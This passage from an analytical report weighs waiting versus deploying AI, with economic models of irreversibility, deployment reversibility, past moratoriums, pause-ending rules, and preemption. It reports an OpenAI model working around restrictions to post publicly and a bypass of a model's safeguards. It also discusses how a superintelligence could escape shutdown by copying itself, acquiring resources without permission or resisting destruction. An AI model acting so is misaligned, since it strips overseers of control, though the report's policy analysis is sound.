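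Greater uncertainty does not always favour waiting. Saphores and Carr studied investment to reduce a pollutant under environmental uncertainty. They found no simple irreversibility effect when uncertainty is small, but concluded that society should curb emissions immediately when it is large enough. So knowing that both courses are partly irreversible and the stakes uncertain is not enough to decide whether to wait.

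### Harm that accumulates with use

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, worked out what determines whether the prospect of learning favours waiting when harm depends on total past use. In their model, people consume a good that may prove toxic in two periods, and the damage reduces later consumption in proportion to the amount that has built up. Better information then has two opposing effects, even if nothing is irreversible. People can expect to be better off because they will adjust their later consumption to what they learn, so they have less reason to economise now. But their later exposure will vary more, because good news will lead them to consume heavily, and this gives cautious people a reason to consume less now.

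The balance depends on the utility function *v*. Absolute risk aversion is *A* = −*v*″/*v*′, and absolute prudence, which measures how strongly people save against future risks, is *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″. Better information lowers present use only if *P* is at least 2*A*. With constant relative risk aversion γ, at consumption level *w*, *A* is γ/*w* and *P* is (γ + 1)/*w*, so the condition becomes γ + 1 ≥ 2γ, or γ ≤ 1. The prospect of learning reduces present use if γ is below one, increases it if γ is above one, and has no effect if γ is exactly one.

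Many economists use coefficients above one. Jones's calculations about AI, for instance, used 1, 2 and 3. Gollier and colleagues report econometric estimates from 0.1 to 100. With a coefficient of 2, the prospect of learning more is a reason for a society to consume somewhat more of a toxic good than it otherwise would. The total may well still be small, and a coefficient of 2 does not justify carelessness.

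Gollier and colleagues add irreversibility by assuming that people cannot remove the substance faster than it decays. If γ is at most one, this strengthens the case for using less now. In a simulation with γ at 0.5, going from no information to the most informative news cuts present use from 10 units to 4, and to less than 2 when removal is impossible. With γ at 2, better information raises present use if removal is possible. If removal is impossible, the effects of better information and irreversibility conflict, and slightly better information lowers present use at some levels of information and raises it at others.

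### Looking for the flexible choice

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the effect is more general than these results suggest, noting that Epstein's condition and the later ones are sufficient but not necessary. They are right that the effect may still hold in a particular problem when a condition fails. The conditions guarantee a direction for every possible kind of news, whereas an actual decision-maker expects only one kind.

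They restate the effect as holding if better information moves today's choice at least as close to the most flexible one as it would otherwise be. In one of their examples, a firm orders machines before it knows the price of its product, and hires workers afterwards. If workers can easily replace machines, a small order leaves the firm the widest range of possible output, and the prospect of learning reduces the order. If workers cannot easily replace machines, a large order leaves the wider range, and the prospect of learning increases it. The firm becomes more flexible in both cases, but it commits less money only in the first.

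A later paper, *The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect*, states that the effect holds if the value of information increases with flexibility. Let F(*x*) be the value of committing *x* when no news is coming, and V(*x*) the extra value that news would add. Without news, the best choice maximises F. With news, it maximises F + V. Moving from the first choice to the second cannot raise F, so V must be at least as high at the second. Learning therefore favours commitments that make the news more valuable, and these are smaller only if news is worth more to those who have committed less.

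Narain and colleagues accept saving for the future as an exception to the irreversibility effect. In one example, a person spreads their wealth over three periods and will later invest in an asset that either quadruples or falls to a quarter of its value. Saving more today keeps more options open. If the person's coefficient of relative risk aversion is 0.5, the prospect of learning the return before investing lowers today's spending from 28.1 to 26.2 per cent of wealth. If the coefficient is 2, it raises spending from 28.9 to 29.7 per cent, because the person worries less about the future. Narain and colleagues ran simulations that separate risk aversion from willingness to shift consumption between periods, and they attribute the exception to a low willingness to shift consumption. It is therefore misleading to say that risk aversion as such defeats the irreversibility effect.

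### Risk that rises with one's own actions

In the examples so far, nobody's actions change the probability that the technology is dangerous, but in practice people's actions often change the probability of a disaster. Pindyck describes a model by Narain and Fisher in which a growing stock of pollutant raises the chance of a catastrophe that permanently reduces welfare to zero. He remarks that this kind of uncertainty has a limited effect, since it only raises the effective discount rate. But society's own emissions partly determine that rate, so society has a reason to limit emissions even if nobody learns anything.

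Learning can strengthen that reason. In the report's first numerical example, the choice in the second period was worth 1.2 without learning and 6 with it. Suppose a decision-maker can use an early version of the technology today and still make that choice later, unless the early version causes a catastrophe, which has a 10 per cent chance of happening. Leaving aside the catastrophe's direct harm, this risk reduces the expected value of the later choice by 0.12 without learning and by 0.6 with it. A benefit of 0.3 today would therefore justify the risk only if no learning were expected.

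Epstein's condition gives the same answer when the chance of catastrophe rises in proportion to use. The value of the future that a catastrophe would destroy is convex in beliefs, so the marginal value of use today is concave in beliefs. This assumes that the decision-maker knows how use affects the chance of catastrophe and that the news will arrive whether or not the technology is used. If the news comes from using the technology, as in Gans's model, the prospect of learning may favour more use.

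### Which result fits which decision about AI

None of these economists was writing about AI, so applying their conditions to it is an inference. A single launch of a system that nobody could withdraw fits the original theorem well. The prospect of learning more before the launch can then only favour waiting, whatever people's attitude to risk, but the theorem doesn't establish whether the information is worth the delay.

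Whether the prospect of learning favours scaling AI more slowly depends on how easily the scaling can be reversed and what harm it could do. A company that can withdraw a product at moderate cost resembles the planner in the upper rows of the adoption table, who should adopt more widely because more information is coming. Harm that builds up as institutions come to depend on AI is closer to the model of the toxic good, where the effect of learning depends on the shape of the utility function. That model is a poor guide to extinction, since it assumes that people survive to adjust their consumption. If each increase in scale adds to the chance of losing control permanently, the catastrophe example is a better fit, and the prospect of learning is a reason to scale less.

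Pindyck's example suggests that the prospect of learning could also be a reason to postpone a pause, if the pause required governments to spend heavily and they could not recover the money. Money spent on equipment for monitoring chips may also be unrecoverable, but the equipment, like the firm's machines, could give governments more ways to respond later. The prospect of learning would then favour building it early.

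Deaths during a delay are also irreversible. They make waiting worse and reduce the value of later information, but the survivors can still decide whether to launch, so the prospect of learning still cannot favour launching now. It would stop favouring delay only if waiting also removed the later choice. If a pause could never end, new information would be as useless after pausing as after an irreversible launch. The quasi-option value would then be zero, and a risk-neutral decision-maker would have to compare pausing and launching by expected value alone.

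## Whether deployment can be undone and a pause would be lifted

A company can reverse some of the several steps in deployment within hours, but may never be able to reverse others. Some past pauses lasted months, while others lasted decades. The argument for delay treats deployment as final and a pause as temporary, but neither is true in every case.

### What it would take to go back

Training an AI model produces its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. How hard a model is to withdraw depends largely on who has copies of its weights and what people have come to use it for.

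| Step | What undoing it would require | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Deleting every copy of the weights | Knowledge of how to build it |
| Using it inside the company | Ending staff access and stopping its tasks | Its actions so far, and any code or later models it helped to make |
| Serving it from company computers | Switching off customers' access | Answers and programs that customers already have |
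| Publishing its weights | Finding and deleting every downloaded copy | In practice, the model itself |
| Letting an economy depend on it | Rebuilding the skills, staff and software it replaced | Losses during the changeover |
| Losing control of it | Overpowering a system that resists | Possibly nobody able to try |

Deleting a newly trained model is simple while its developer holds the only copies. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their 2026 bill in the US Congress, proposes a federal agency that would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from AI systems and the destruction of any superintelligence. The proposal assumes that a superintelligence would let itself be destroyed.

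Deleting a model would not erase what its developer had learned. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress. Nobody could have withdrawn that idea once its inventors had published it. In 1979 the US government sued to stop a magazine from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case as moot after similar information appeared elsewhere.

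A company can also easily stop using a model internally, though the effects of that use may be hard to undo. When OpenAI's long-running model worked around restrictions, the company paused access to it but could not take back the result the model had posted publicly.

### A model withdrawn for eighteen days

A company can quickly withdraw a model that it serves from its own systems, as events in June 2026 showed. On 12 June, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that complying meant disabling both models for every customer. The models had launched three days earlier, according to Stan's *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

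Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company objected that the demonstration it had seen exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass.

Miller (2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review. According to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, Anthropic had meanwhile worked with regulators and added a classifier, a program that screens for attempts to exploit the models.

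The order stopped further use but could not recall anything customers had obtained in the first three days. It also worked because one company controlled access to the models and obeyed. With those qualifications, serving a model this way is close to the case in which development costs little to undo. In that case, the economics favours going ahead and reversing course after bad news.

### Weights that nobody can recall

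The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. Within two weeks, Italy's data protection authority blocked the company's chatbot, and in February South Korea suspended new downloads of its app for about two months. Neither measure affected the weights, which people around the world had already downloaded. Also in February, the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China.

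OpenAI acknowledged the same problem when it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Attackers might retrain the model for harmful purposes, and the company would have no way to revoke their access. Because publication can't be undone, a developer that is unsure whether a model is dangerous has a reason to serve it from its own computers first. Theft of the weights would be just as hard to reverse.

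### Dependence and loss of control

Once people rely on a model, it can be hard to withdraw even when its developer holds every copy. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users had become attached to the older model, and after protests OpenAI restored it to paying customers within days. If an economy had handed its payment systems or hospital records to AI, people would have much stronger reasons to resist a shutdown. Reversal would then get gradually harder as people lost skills and discarded older software, and no single decision would mark the point at which it became impractical.

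Some critics of the warnings about superintelligence think people would have many chances to intervene. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls these "checkpoints". The psychologist Steven Pinker says the way to deal with a malevolent, tamper-proof computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and co-authors argue that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and chips until the whole economy was automated. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice an attack and turn the computers off, though he has since expressed more concern.

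Swoboda and colleagues are not convinced by the later checkpoints, the chances to stop a superintelligence after it is built. It could copy itself to other networks, obtain money and equipment without permission, or become so integrated into power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause widespread disruption. They consider it better to intervene when deciding whether to build one, but people would have to recognise the danger in advance and cooperate to prevent it. New abilities are hard to predict, and no leading AI laboratory joined the pause that the 2023 open letter requested.

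Their objections to the later checkpoints apply to a system far more capable than its makers, not to weaker systems, which people may still be able to shut down, as Anthropic did in June 2026. If a developer can control its model, the first clearly irreversible step is letting someone else get the weights. If a system is able to escape, that step might be running it for the first time, before any customer has access. A pause that covers only public release would therefore come too late for systems able to escape and be stricter than necessary for many that their developers can control.

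### How earlier pauses ended

Experience with other technologies gives some indication of whether governments and scientists lift their pauses.

| Pause | Began | Ended | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant-DNA experiments | July 1974 | February 1975 | Scientists agreed on safety rules |
| US funding of gain-of-function research | October 2014 | December 2017 | A new federal review process |
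| EU approvals of new genetically modified crops | October 1998 | May 2004 | New laws on labelling and tracing, and pressure from a trade complaint |
| US civil supersonic flight over land | April 1973 | Repeal ordered in June 2025 | An executive order |
| Germany's oldest nuclear reactors | March 2011 | Never lifted | A three-month suspension became a permanent phase-out |

Recombinant-DNA research joins genetic material from different organisms. The biologists who called for the moratorium wanted to continue the work themselves, and within seven months they met at Asilomar in California to decide how. Their guidelines allowed most experiments under suitable containment but, as Scher and colleagues note, still prohibited some especially dangerous ones, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. The moratorium is the best precedent for a pause that AI researchers might impose on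 themselves.

The gain-of-function pause covered federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The US government said at the start that the pause would last while it developed a new policy, and it lifted the pause once it had one, more than three years later. A lifted pause can be followed by another. In May 2025 an executive order again suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a further policy was developed.

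Europe formally ended its halt on approving genetically modified crops, but the farming that the halt had interrupted barely resumed. The first approval, in 2004, was for importing a sweetcorn, not for growing it. More than half of EU countries later opted out of growing genetically modified crops, and two decades after the halt ended, the only one that European farmers grew commercially was a maize approved in 1998.

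American regulators never meant the supersonic ban to be temporary, so its fifty-two years are better evidence of how long a rule can last than of governments breaking promises to lift one. Congress had stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, leaving few domestic companies with a strong interest in repeal. AI companies are much richer and would have far more reason to lobby for an end to a pause.

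Germany is the clearest example of a temporary measure becoming permanent. The government extended reactor lifetimes the year before the Fukushima accident, but after the accident it suspended the country's oldest reactors for three months, and they never restarted. Parliament then voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022, and the last three closed in April 2023.

Each pause that ended was replaced by something, usually a set of rules that let the activity resume. But five cases are too few to establish a pattern, and people remember them partly because they were controversial. Other examples could lead to a different conclusion. Japan shut down all its reactors after the same accident but began restarting them in 2015 under new safety rules. Belgium passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2003 and repealed it in 2025. Bans on human cloning, by contrast, remain in force in many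 countries with no sign of ending.

### How long policies last

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff has collected more systematic evidence on over 800 state policies put to close referendums in the United States since 1900. He compares policies that narrowly passed with policies that narrowly failed, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. Passing made a policy more than 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later. He found similar persistence in congressional legislation and in referendums abroad.

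A narrowly adopted pause might therefore last well beyond the circumstances that led to it. By the same figures, a policy that narrowly failed was much less likely to be in force decades later, so legislators who reject a pause today, expecting to adopt one if the evidence worsens, may miss their chance.

These were mostly ordinary laws with no planned end, so they are an imperfect guide to a pause meant to be temporary. Freitas-Groff has also said that policies tended to persist less if they affected more people or received more news coverage before the vote. A pause on frontier AI would affect many people and attract constant attention, so it may be easier to end than a typical state law.

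### Why a pause on AI might become indefinite

Matthew Barnett, who used the industrial revolution to object that the option value argument proves too much, has also argued that an AI pause could become permanent by default. In 2023 he estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that restrictions would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, with no predictable end date. He suggested this could happen if governments openly banned the technology, extended a pause they had intended to be temporary, or regulated so strictly that nobody could comply. He compared the last possibility to nuclear power in the United States, where building reactors is legal but capacity has been almost flat since 1990.

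He expects extensions mainly because nobody can prove an AI system safe. Many people worry that a dangerous system would hide its intentions even under close examination, so a government that demanded proof before lifting a pause might wait for decades. People who fear losing their jobs could join those worried about extinction in supporting the pause. Some moral theories would also support an extremely long pause. Bostrom's 2003 essay, for example, suggested that a delay of over 10 million years might be worthwhile if it reduced existential risk by one percentage point.

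The June 2026 suspension supports part of Barnett's argument about standards of proof. Anthropic suspected that perfect resistance to bypasses was not yet possible, so the models might still be unavailable if the government had insisted on it. The government accepted stronger safeguards instead, and the suspension lasted less than three weeks. But the dispute concerned two finished products from one company, so it is weak evidence of how governments would end a worldwide halt to development.

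Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* describes how leaders might postpone a launch indefinitely without ever deciding to abandon it. They might balk each time a launch date approached, like a swimmer who resolves to enter cold water but stops at the edge. Even consistent leaders might keep postponing if each generation in power was healthy and expected to live for decades, because each would have its own reasons to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he is more concerned about cases where a single developer dominates or an international body has wide discretion.

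How a pause ends therefore depends partly on who imposes it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom most favours a pause by a leading developer that uses some of its lead to take extra precautions, since such a pause expires when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, and he expects it to be harder to lift if it results from a political movement that stigmatises superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. A worldwide prohibition with strict enforcement is the most likely of the three to become permanent, because development could not continue elsewhere and add to the pressure to end it.

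Barnett doubts that a very long pause could last without something close to a world government. Countries have failed to eliminate tax havens, and he expects the rewards for breaking an AI pause to be much larger. Preventing progress for decades might therefore require a global police state, whose effects on institutions could outlast the pause. Otherwise, the pause collapses, as the 1958 nuclear test moratorium did when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. In 1963 a treaty banned all but underground tests, and Barnett counts the episode among the moratoriums that became permanent.

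Critics of his argument replied that an indefinite pause is unlikely because it would require totalitarian rule, and most governments would end the pause rather than accept that. One added that campaigning for a pause can do most of its good by producing shorter or weaker restrictions. Another suggested that governments could lift a pause gradually, with experts approving particular kinds of system as they became confident in them. These replies give more reason to doubt that a pause would be permanent than to doubt that it would last five or ten years too long.

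### What builds up during a pause

Lifting a pause may not return the world to where it was when the pause began. If companies keep improving chips and algorithms but stop training larger models, they build up an "overhang" of unused capacity for a sudden advance. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that progress after the pause could then be faster and riskier than if AI had advanced steadily, and that people would have no experience with the intermediate systems. In an extreme case, the pause might last until dangerous models could run on consumer hardware, at which point nobody could control them.

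Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms bring about a threefold gain in training efficiency each year. Barnett estimates that the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. If both trends continued during a pause, with the price halving every two and a half years, the same budget would buy roughly twice as much effective training after six months, 16 times as much after two years and nearly 1,000 times as much after five.

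The five-year figure is probably too high, because researchers test many new algorithms in large training runs and investors would buy fewer chips if nobody could use them for new models. A short pause creates little overhang. But Barnett points out that a large overhang would be a reason not to lift a long pause, since officials could see that capabilities would jump when it ended. Ending the pause might seem more dangerous the longer they waited.

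The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is meant to avoid this by prohibiting large training runs and research into more capable AI and more efficient chips. This would slow the build-up, though companies could keep making and using existing kinds of chip under monitoring. Scher and colleagues admit that leaving chips in place would let a country that broke the treaty move quickly. If everyone had dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but people would lose the benefits of existing AI.

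Governments could also lift a pause gradually by raising the limit on training in steps, as in Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit. This would let people adapt to intermediate systems, but it would work only if governments could still enforce a limit when the pause ended.

### Expiry dates and conditions for resumption

An expiry date is the simplest protection against an indefinite pause, but it can remove the benefit of waiting. In the report's first numerical example, developing now is worth 3.2. Waiting is worth 6 because the decision-maker goes ahead after good news and stops after bad news. If *q* is the chance that a pause stays in place despite good news, and *e* is the chance that development resumes despite bad news, waiting is worth 6(1 − *q*) − 4.8*e*.

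| How the pause ends | *q* | *e* | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always according to the evidence | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Never | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| On a fixed date, whatever the evidence | 0 | 1 | 1.2 |
| By a review that errs 20% of the time either way | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.84 |
| By a review that errs 30% of the time either way | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.76 |

If the only danger is that the pause will not end after good news, waiting remains better than developing now as long as the chance of that, *q*, is below about 47 per cent. Barnett's estimate of 10 to 50 per cent cannot simply be used as *q*, because it is the probability that long restrictions will come about at all, and a pause that lasts too long may still end. If a review can err in both directions, its error rate must be below about 26 per cent for waiting to remain better. These thresholds come from invented payoffs, but they show why the quality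 of the review matters as well as whether it takes place.

A pause that expires on a fixed date regardless of the evidence is worth only 1.2, the same as waiting without learning anything. It would be worth more if developers heeded bad news once they were free to resume. Legislators could make the pause expire unless they voted to renew it, so that those who wanted to extend it would have to present evidence. This would keep the pause from becoming permanent through neglect, though legislators could still renew it out of habit or let it lapse because they couldn't agree.

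The other common proposal is to state in advance what must happen before development resumes. Under Sanders and Casar's bill, the pause on advanced AI would last until a new federal body was running and had set clear rules and procedures for reviewing models. Officials could meet this condition by completing specific tasks, as they did before ending the gain-of-function pause. But the condition does not require anyone to show that AI is safe, and a government that was slow to create the agency could prolong the pause without any new evidence of danger.

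The same bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which its summary defines to include systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Some development would therefore remain illegal after the temporary pause ended. The bill sets no condition for ending the ban, though a later Congress could repeal it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

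A safety-based condition for lifting a pause, such as the scientific consensus that the *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for, addresses the danger more directly, but it is harder to tell when it has been met. Governments could reduce that uncertainty by specifying who would judge the evidence, which tests they would use, and when reviews would take place. They would still need to be able to revise the tests, since nobody can specify today every safeguard a future system will need.

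### How the draft treaty would end

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues has no expiry date. The accompanying paper suggests conditions that might justify lifting the halt, though it leaves the details open:

- Alignment researchers have years of success in solving related problems.
- There is an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
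- A globally monitored project is ready to develop AI with due caution.

World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power before they agree to lift a pause. Each condition would address a real problem but also give someone another reason to keep the pause in place.

The treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would have to agree on any amendment. It would hold a review conference every three years, open to all members. A technical body could change details such as the training limits, subject to the Council's veto. That body could also test models trained within the limits to help decide whether to revise those limits. The treaty therefore provides some opportunity to learn and to relax its rules in stages.

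The reviews would not end the halt unless the Council acted, and either the United States or China could block an amendment. Scher and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it protects the rules from short-term pressure to weaken them. It also means that the claim "whoever imposes a pause can end it" would be true only of the two countries together. If China concluded that superintelligence was safe and the United States did not, the halt would continue.

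A country could withdraw from the agreement with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. But it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other countries could still use sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military force against it if there was credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Withdrawing would therefore not allow a country to resume development.

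Nobody knows whether such strict terms would hold. Treaties of unlimited duration can be hard to amend, yet they sometimes collapse. The United States and the Soviet Union signed one on intermediate-range missiles in 1987, and the United States left it in 2019, accusing Russia of violations. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. A halt that ended this way would be reversible in the ordinary sense, but it would have ended because of fear of a rival, without evidence that the technology was safe.

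### The case for waiting before regulating

Option value can also support waiting to regulate AI. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) applies the theory of business investment to legislation, treating the ability to legislate later as a "regulatory real option", comparable to a company's right to invest later. Waiting lets a government see where problems arise before it acts, while legislating early risks getting the rules wrong. Rinehart adds that waiting does not leave AI unregulated, because consumer protection law, product recalls and hundreds of existing federal rules and standards already apply.

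The argument has the same structure as the case for pausing AI, with early regulation as the step that is hard to reverse. It depends on rules being hard to repeal, since otherwise a government could legislate now and correct its mistakes later. Rinehart does not argue for that premise, but Freitas-Groff's findings and the German phase-out give it some support.

An early pause could also make a later one harder to achieve. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists fourteen dangers, one of which is that people would see a premature pause as pointless and be less willing to pause when it mattered. Even unsuccessful calls for a pause might discredit those who had warned of danger if no catastrophe followed. Another danger is that bad rules could divert effort into paperwork without reducing the real risks. These are reasons to time a pause carefully, but not to delay building the ability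 to impose one.

Waiting to regulate has value only if the government can still act on what it learns. A regulator that discovers a fault in a hosted model can order the company to withdraw the model, but this doesn't work once the company has published the weights. Rinehart suggests that detection is more important than prevention for existential risks, but people can't always stop a dangerous system after detecting it.

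## What a delay buys while rivals continue

The value of a month's delay depends on how much safer AI becomes during that month, which nobody has measured. It also depends on whether the choice is still open when the month ends. In Arrow and Fisher's example, nobody else could cut down the forest while the authority decided, but a rival may go ahead while an AI developer waits.

### How much protection a month produces

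In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan models a late stage of AI development, from a system that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task. In the model, a laboratory divides its computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer, and faces the danger of an irreversible loss of control.

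Part of this danger comes from operating a model at all, because in any month it may act against its developers' intentions. Gan calls this state hazard, and it adds up for as long as the model is in use. The rest, step hazard, comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far the laboratory advances, not on how long the advance takes. There is no step hazard during a pause, but the existing model can still cause a catastrophe.

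Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, that protects against both. If *F* is the level of capability and *g* is the speed at which it rises, the chance of catastrophe per month is

[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *g*] × e^(−*S*),

where *h* is the danger of operating a model at that level and *k* is the danger of each unit of advance. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the danger of every later model.

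If safety research achieves nothing, slowing development can raise the risk of catastrophe, because dangerous models run for more months before the same advance is complete. In Gan's scenario, limiting the computing power available for capability research stretches development from 18 months to 30 and, with useless safety research, raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Under the same assumption, a complete 12-month pause at the very start lowers it by 4.7 points, because the first model is barely dangerous and the laboratory resumes with more computing power, so it passes through the dangerous levels faster. The overhang of computing power therefore reduces the risk, contrary to the usual worry, but only if advancing quickly is no more dangerous per step than advancing slowly.

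When safety research works, an extra month of delay is worthwhile if the knowledge it adds, multiplied by the danger still ahead, exceeds the danger of waiting. In the scenario, with ordinary safety work, a pause is worth most in the early months. From about month 16, it does more harm than good, because the current model is already dangerous and little development remains that the new knowledge could make safer. Bostrom's timing model favours a late pause because he expects safety work to go fastest once the system exists. Gan finds that a later pause is clearly better if stronger models triple the productivity of safety research and half of what researchers learn early becomes useless for later models. In that case, the best time to begin a year-long pause is just after month nine.

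### Where the scenario's numbers come from

Gan takes the main inputs from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published in August 2026. The forecasters judged that development at full speed would take 18 months and carry a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. They thought the risk would fall to about 40 per cent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. They also judged that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped advancing.

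Gan treats the regime with assessors as equivalent to a 12-month pause. For such a pause to cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, Gan calculates that a month of ordinary safety work must remove 8.3 per cent of all later danger. If the laboratory put all its computing power into safety, the danger would halve every 2.9 months.

The figure of 2.9 months is therefore the forecasters' judgment of how much the pause would cut the risk, converted into months. If they had thought the same pause would cut the risk only to 60 per cent, Gan's method would give almost seven months. Gan says the scenario's numbers are not estimates, and notes that AI researchers give much lower risks in surveys, with medians of 5 to 10 per cent.

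The scenario is more useful for showing what a regulator would need to know. Suppose the regulator promises that the danger will never exceed a ceiling of about 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies, and that no advance will come more than a year late. Operating the final model without protection would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Reaching the ceiling would take nearly six halvings of that danger, or 17 months of research with all the laboratory's computing power. The laboratory has 30 months, in which it must also develop the models. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as the forecasters' judgments imply, nobody can keep both promises.

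Gan proposes that the laboratory spend a year on safety research alone and develop afterwards. Its computing power quadruples in that year, so the original development path then takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to more safety research. This plan works if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. At that lower limit, which Gan calls the productivity bound, the risk of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent in the full-speed scenario.

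Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' services and receive nothing for the first 30 months. If the regulator could be sure that safety research was as productive as assumed, another plan would keep both promises with the same 8 per cent risk, and customers would lose only 4.1 per cent. It is therefore valuable to find out how well safety research works before deciding how long to wait. But Gan assumes that the laboratory obeys the rule, and represents the rival only by the one-year limit on delay.

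### Six weeks at Anthropic

Actual delays have been much shorter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that capabilities should advance at a pace that gives risk prevention "time to keep up". On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

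In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that its main purpose is to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to work such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

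In a response to Amodei, the AI Futures Project estimated that postponing one training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

The gap probably has several causes. Anthropic's researchers can still use existing models and run smaller experiments, and other companies have not stopped. Computing power also keeps growing during a halt, which makes up for some of the lost time. In Gan's equations, a laboratory that halted all capability research for six weeks at the start, far more than Anthropic halted, would finish only about 15 days late.

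If dangerous systems arrive two or three days later, ordinary safety work in the extra time would remove less than 1 per cent of the later danger, at the rate in Gan's scenario. Most of the benefit must therefore come from what Anthropic does differently during the six weeks, such as assigning more people to alignment and making the weights harder to steal. The estimate of two to three days does not measure that benefit.

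A rule that applies to every new model could have a larger effect. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock simulated such waits in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), using the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI research speeds up. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. They say the effect is modest because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain an extra year or two.

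These results depend heavily on the model. In Gan's scenario, a company would have to do its research with AI models from 21 months earlier to delay its progress by a year. Any such rule slows only the companies that follow it.

### When a rival can take the choice away

In the report's first numerical example, waiting is worth 6 and developing now 3.2, but only if the choice is still open afterwards. Suppose that a rival may develop the technology during the wait, with probability *r*, and that developing first would keep the rival out. If the rival goes ahead, the decision-maker misses the gain of 10 in the good state but still suffers the loss of 12 in the bad one, for an expected loss of 4.8. Waiting is then worth

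6(1 − *r*) − 4.8*r*,

which is more than 3.2 only if *r* is below about 26 per cent. Above that, the decision-maker should develop now. Economists call this preemption, acting early because a rival who acts first would take the prize.

It might seem that a bad enough catastrophe would still make both sides hold back. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. Two players can each deploy a powerful AI system at a cost *I*. With probability *s* the system is safe and yields a prize *V*, of which the second player receives a fraction *f*. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each player *D*, whoever caused it. The player who moves first can expect

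(1 − *f*)*sV* − (1 − *s*)*D* − *I*,

and the player who is beaten can expect

*fsV* − (1 − *s*)*D*.

Subtracting one from the other gives the advantage of moving first,

(1 − 2*f*)*sV* − *I*.

Each player would suffer the catastrophe equally after moving first or being beaten, so its size doesn't affect which of the two a player prefers. If the winner takes everything (*f* = 0), a player prefers to move first whenever *V* exceeds *I*/*s*.

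A player who considered only whether deployment was worth its costs and risks would require a larger prize. A social planner would require an even larger one, because it counts the catastrophe once for each player. The table gives the smallest prize that justifies deployment when *I* is 10, the system is 80 per cent likely to be safe and the winner takes everything.

| Reason for deploying | Catastrophe costs each player 100 | Catastrophe costs each player 1,000 |
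|---|---|---|
| To avoid being beaten | 12.5 | 12.5 |
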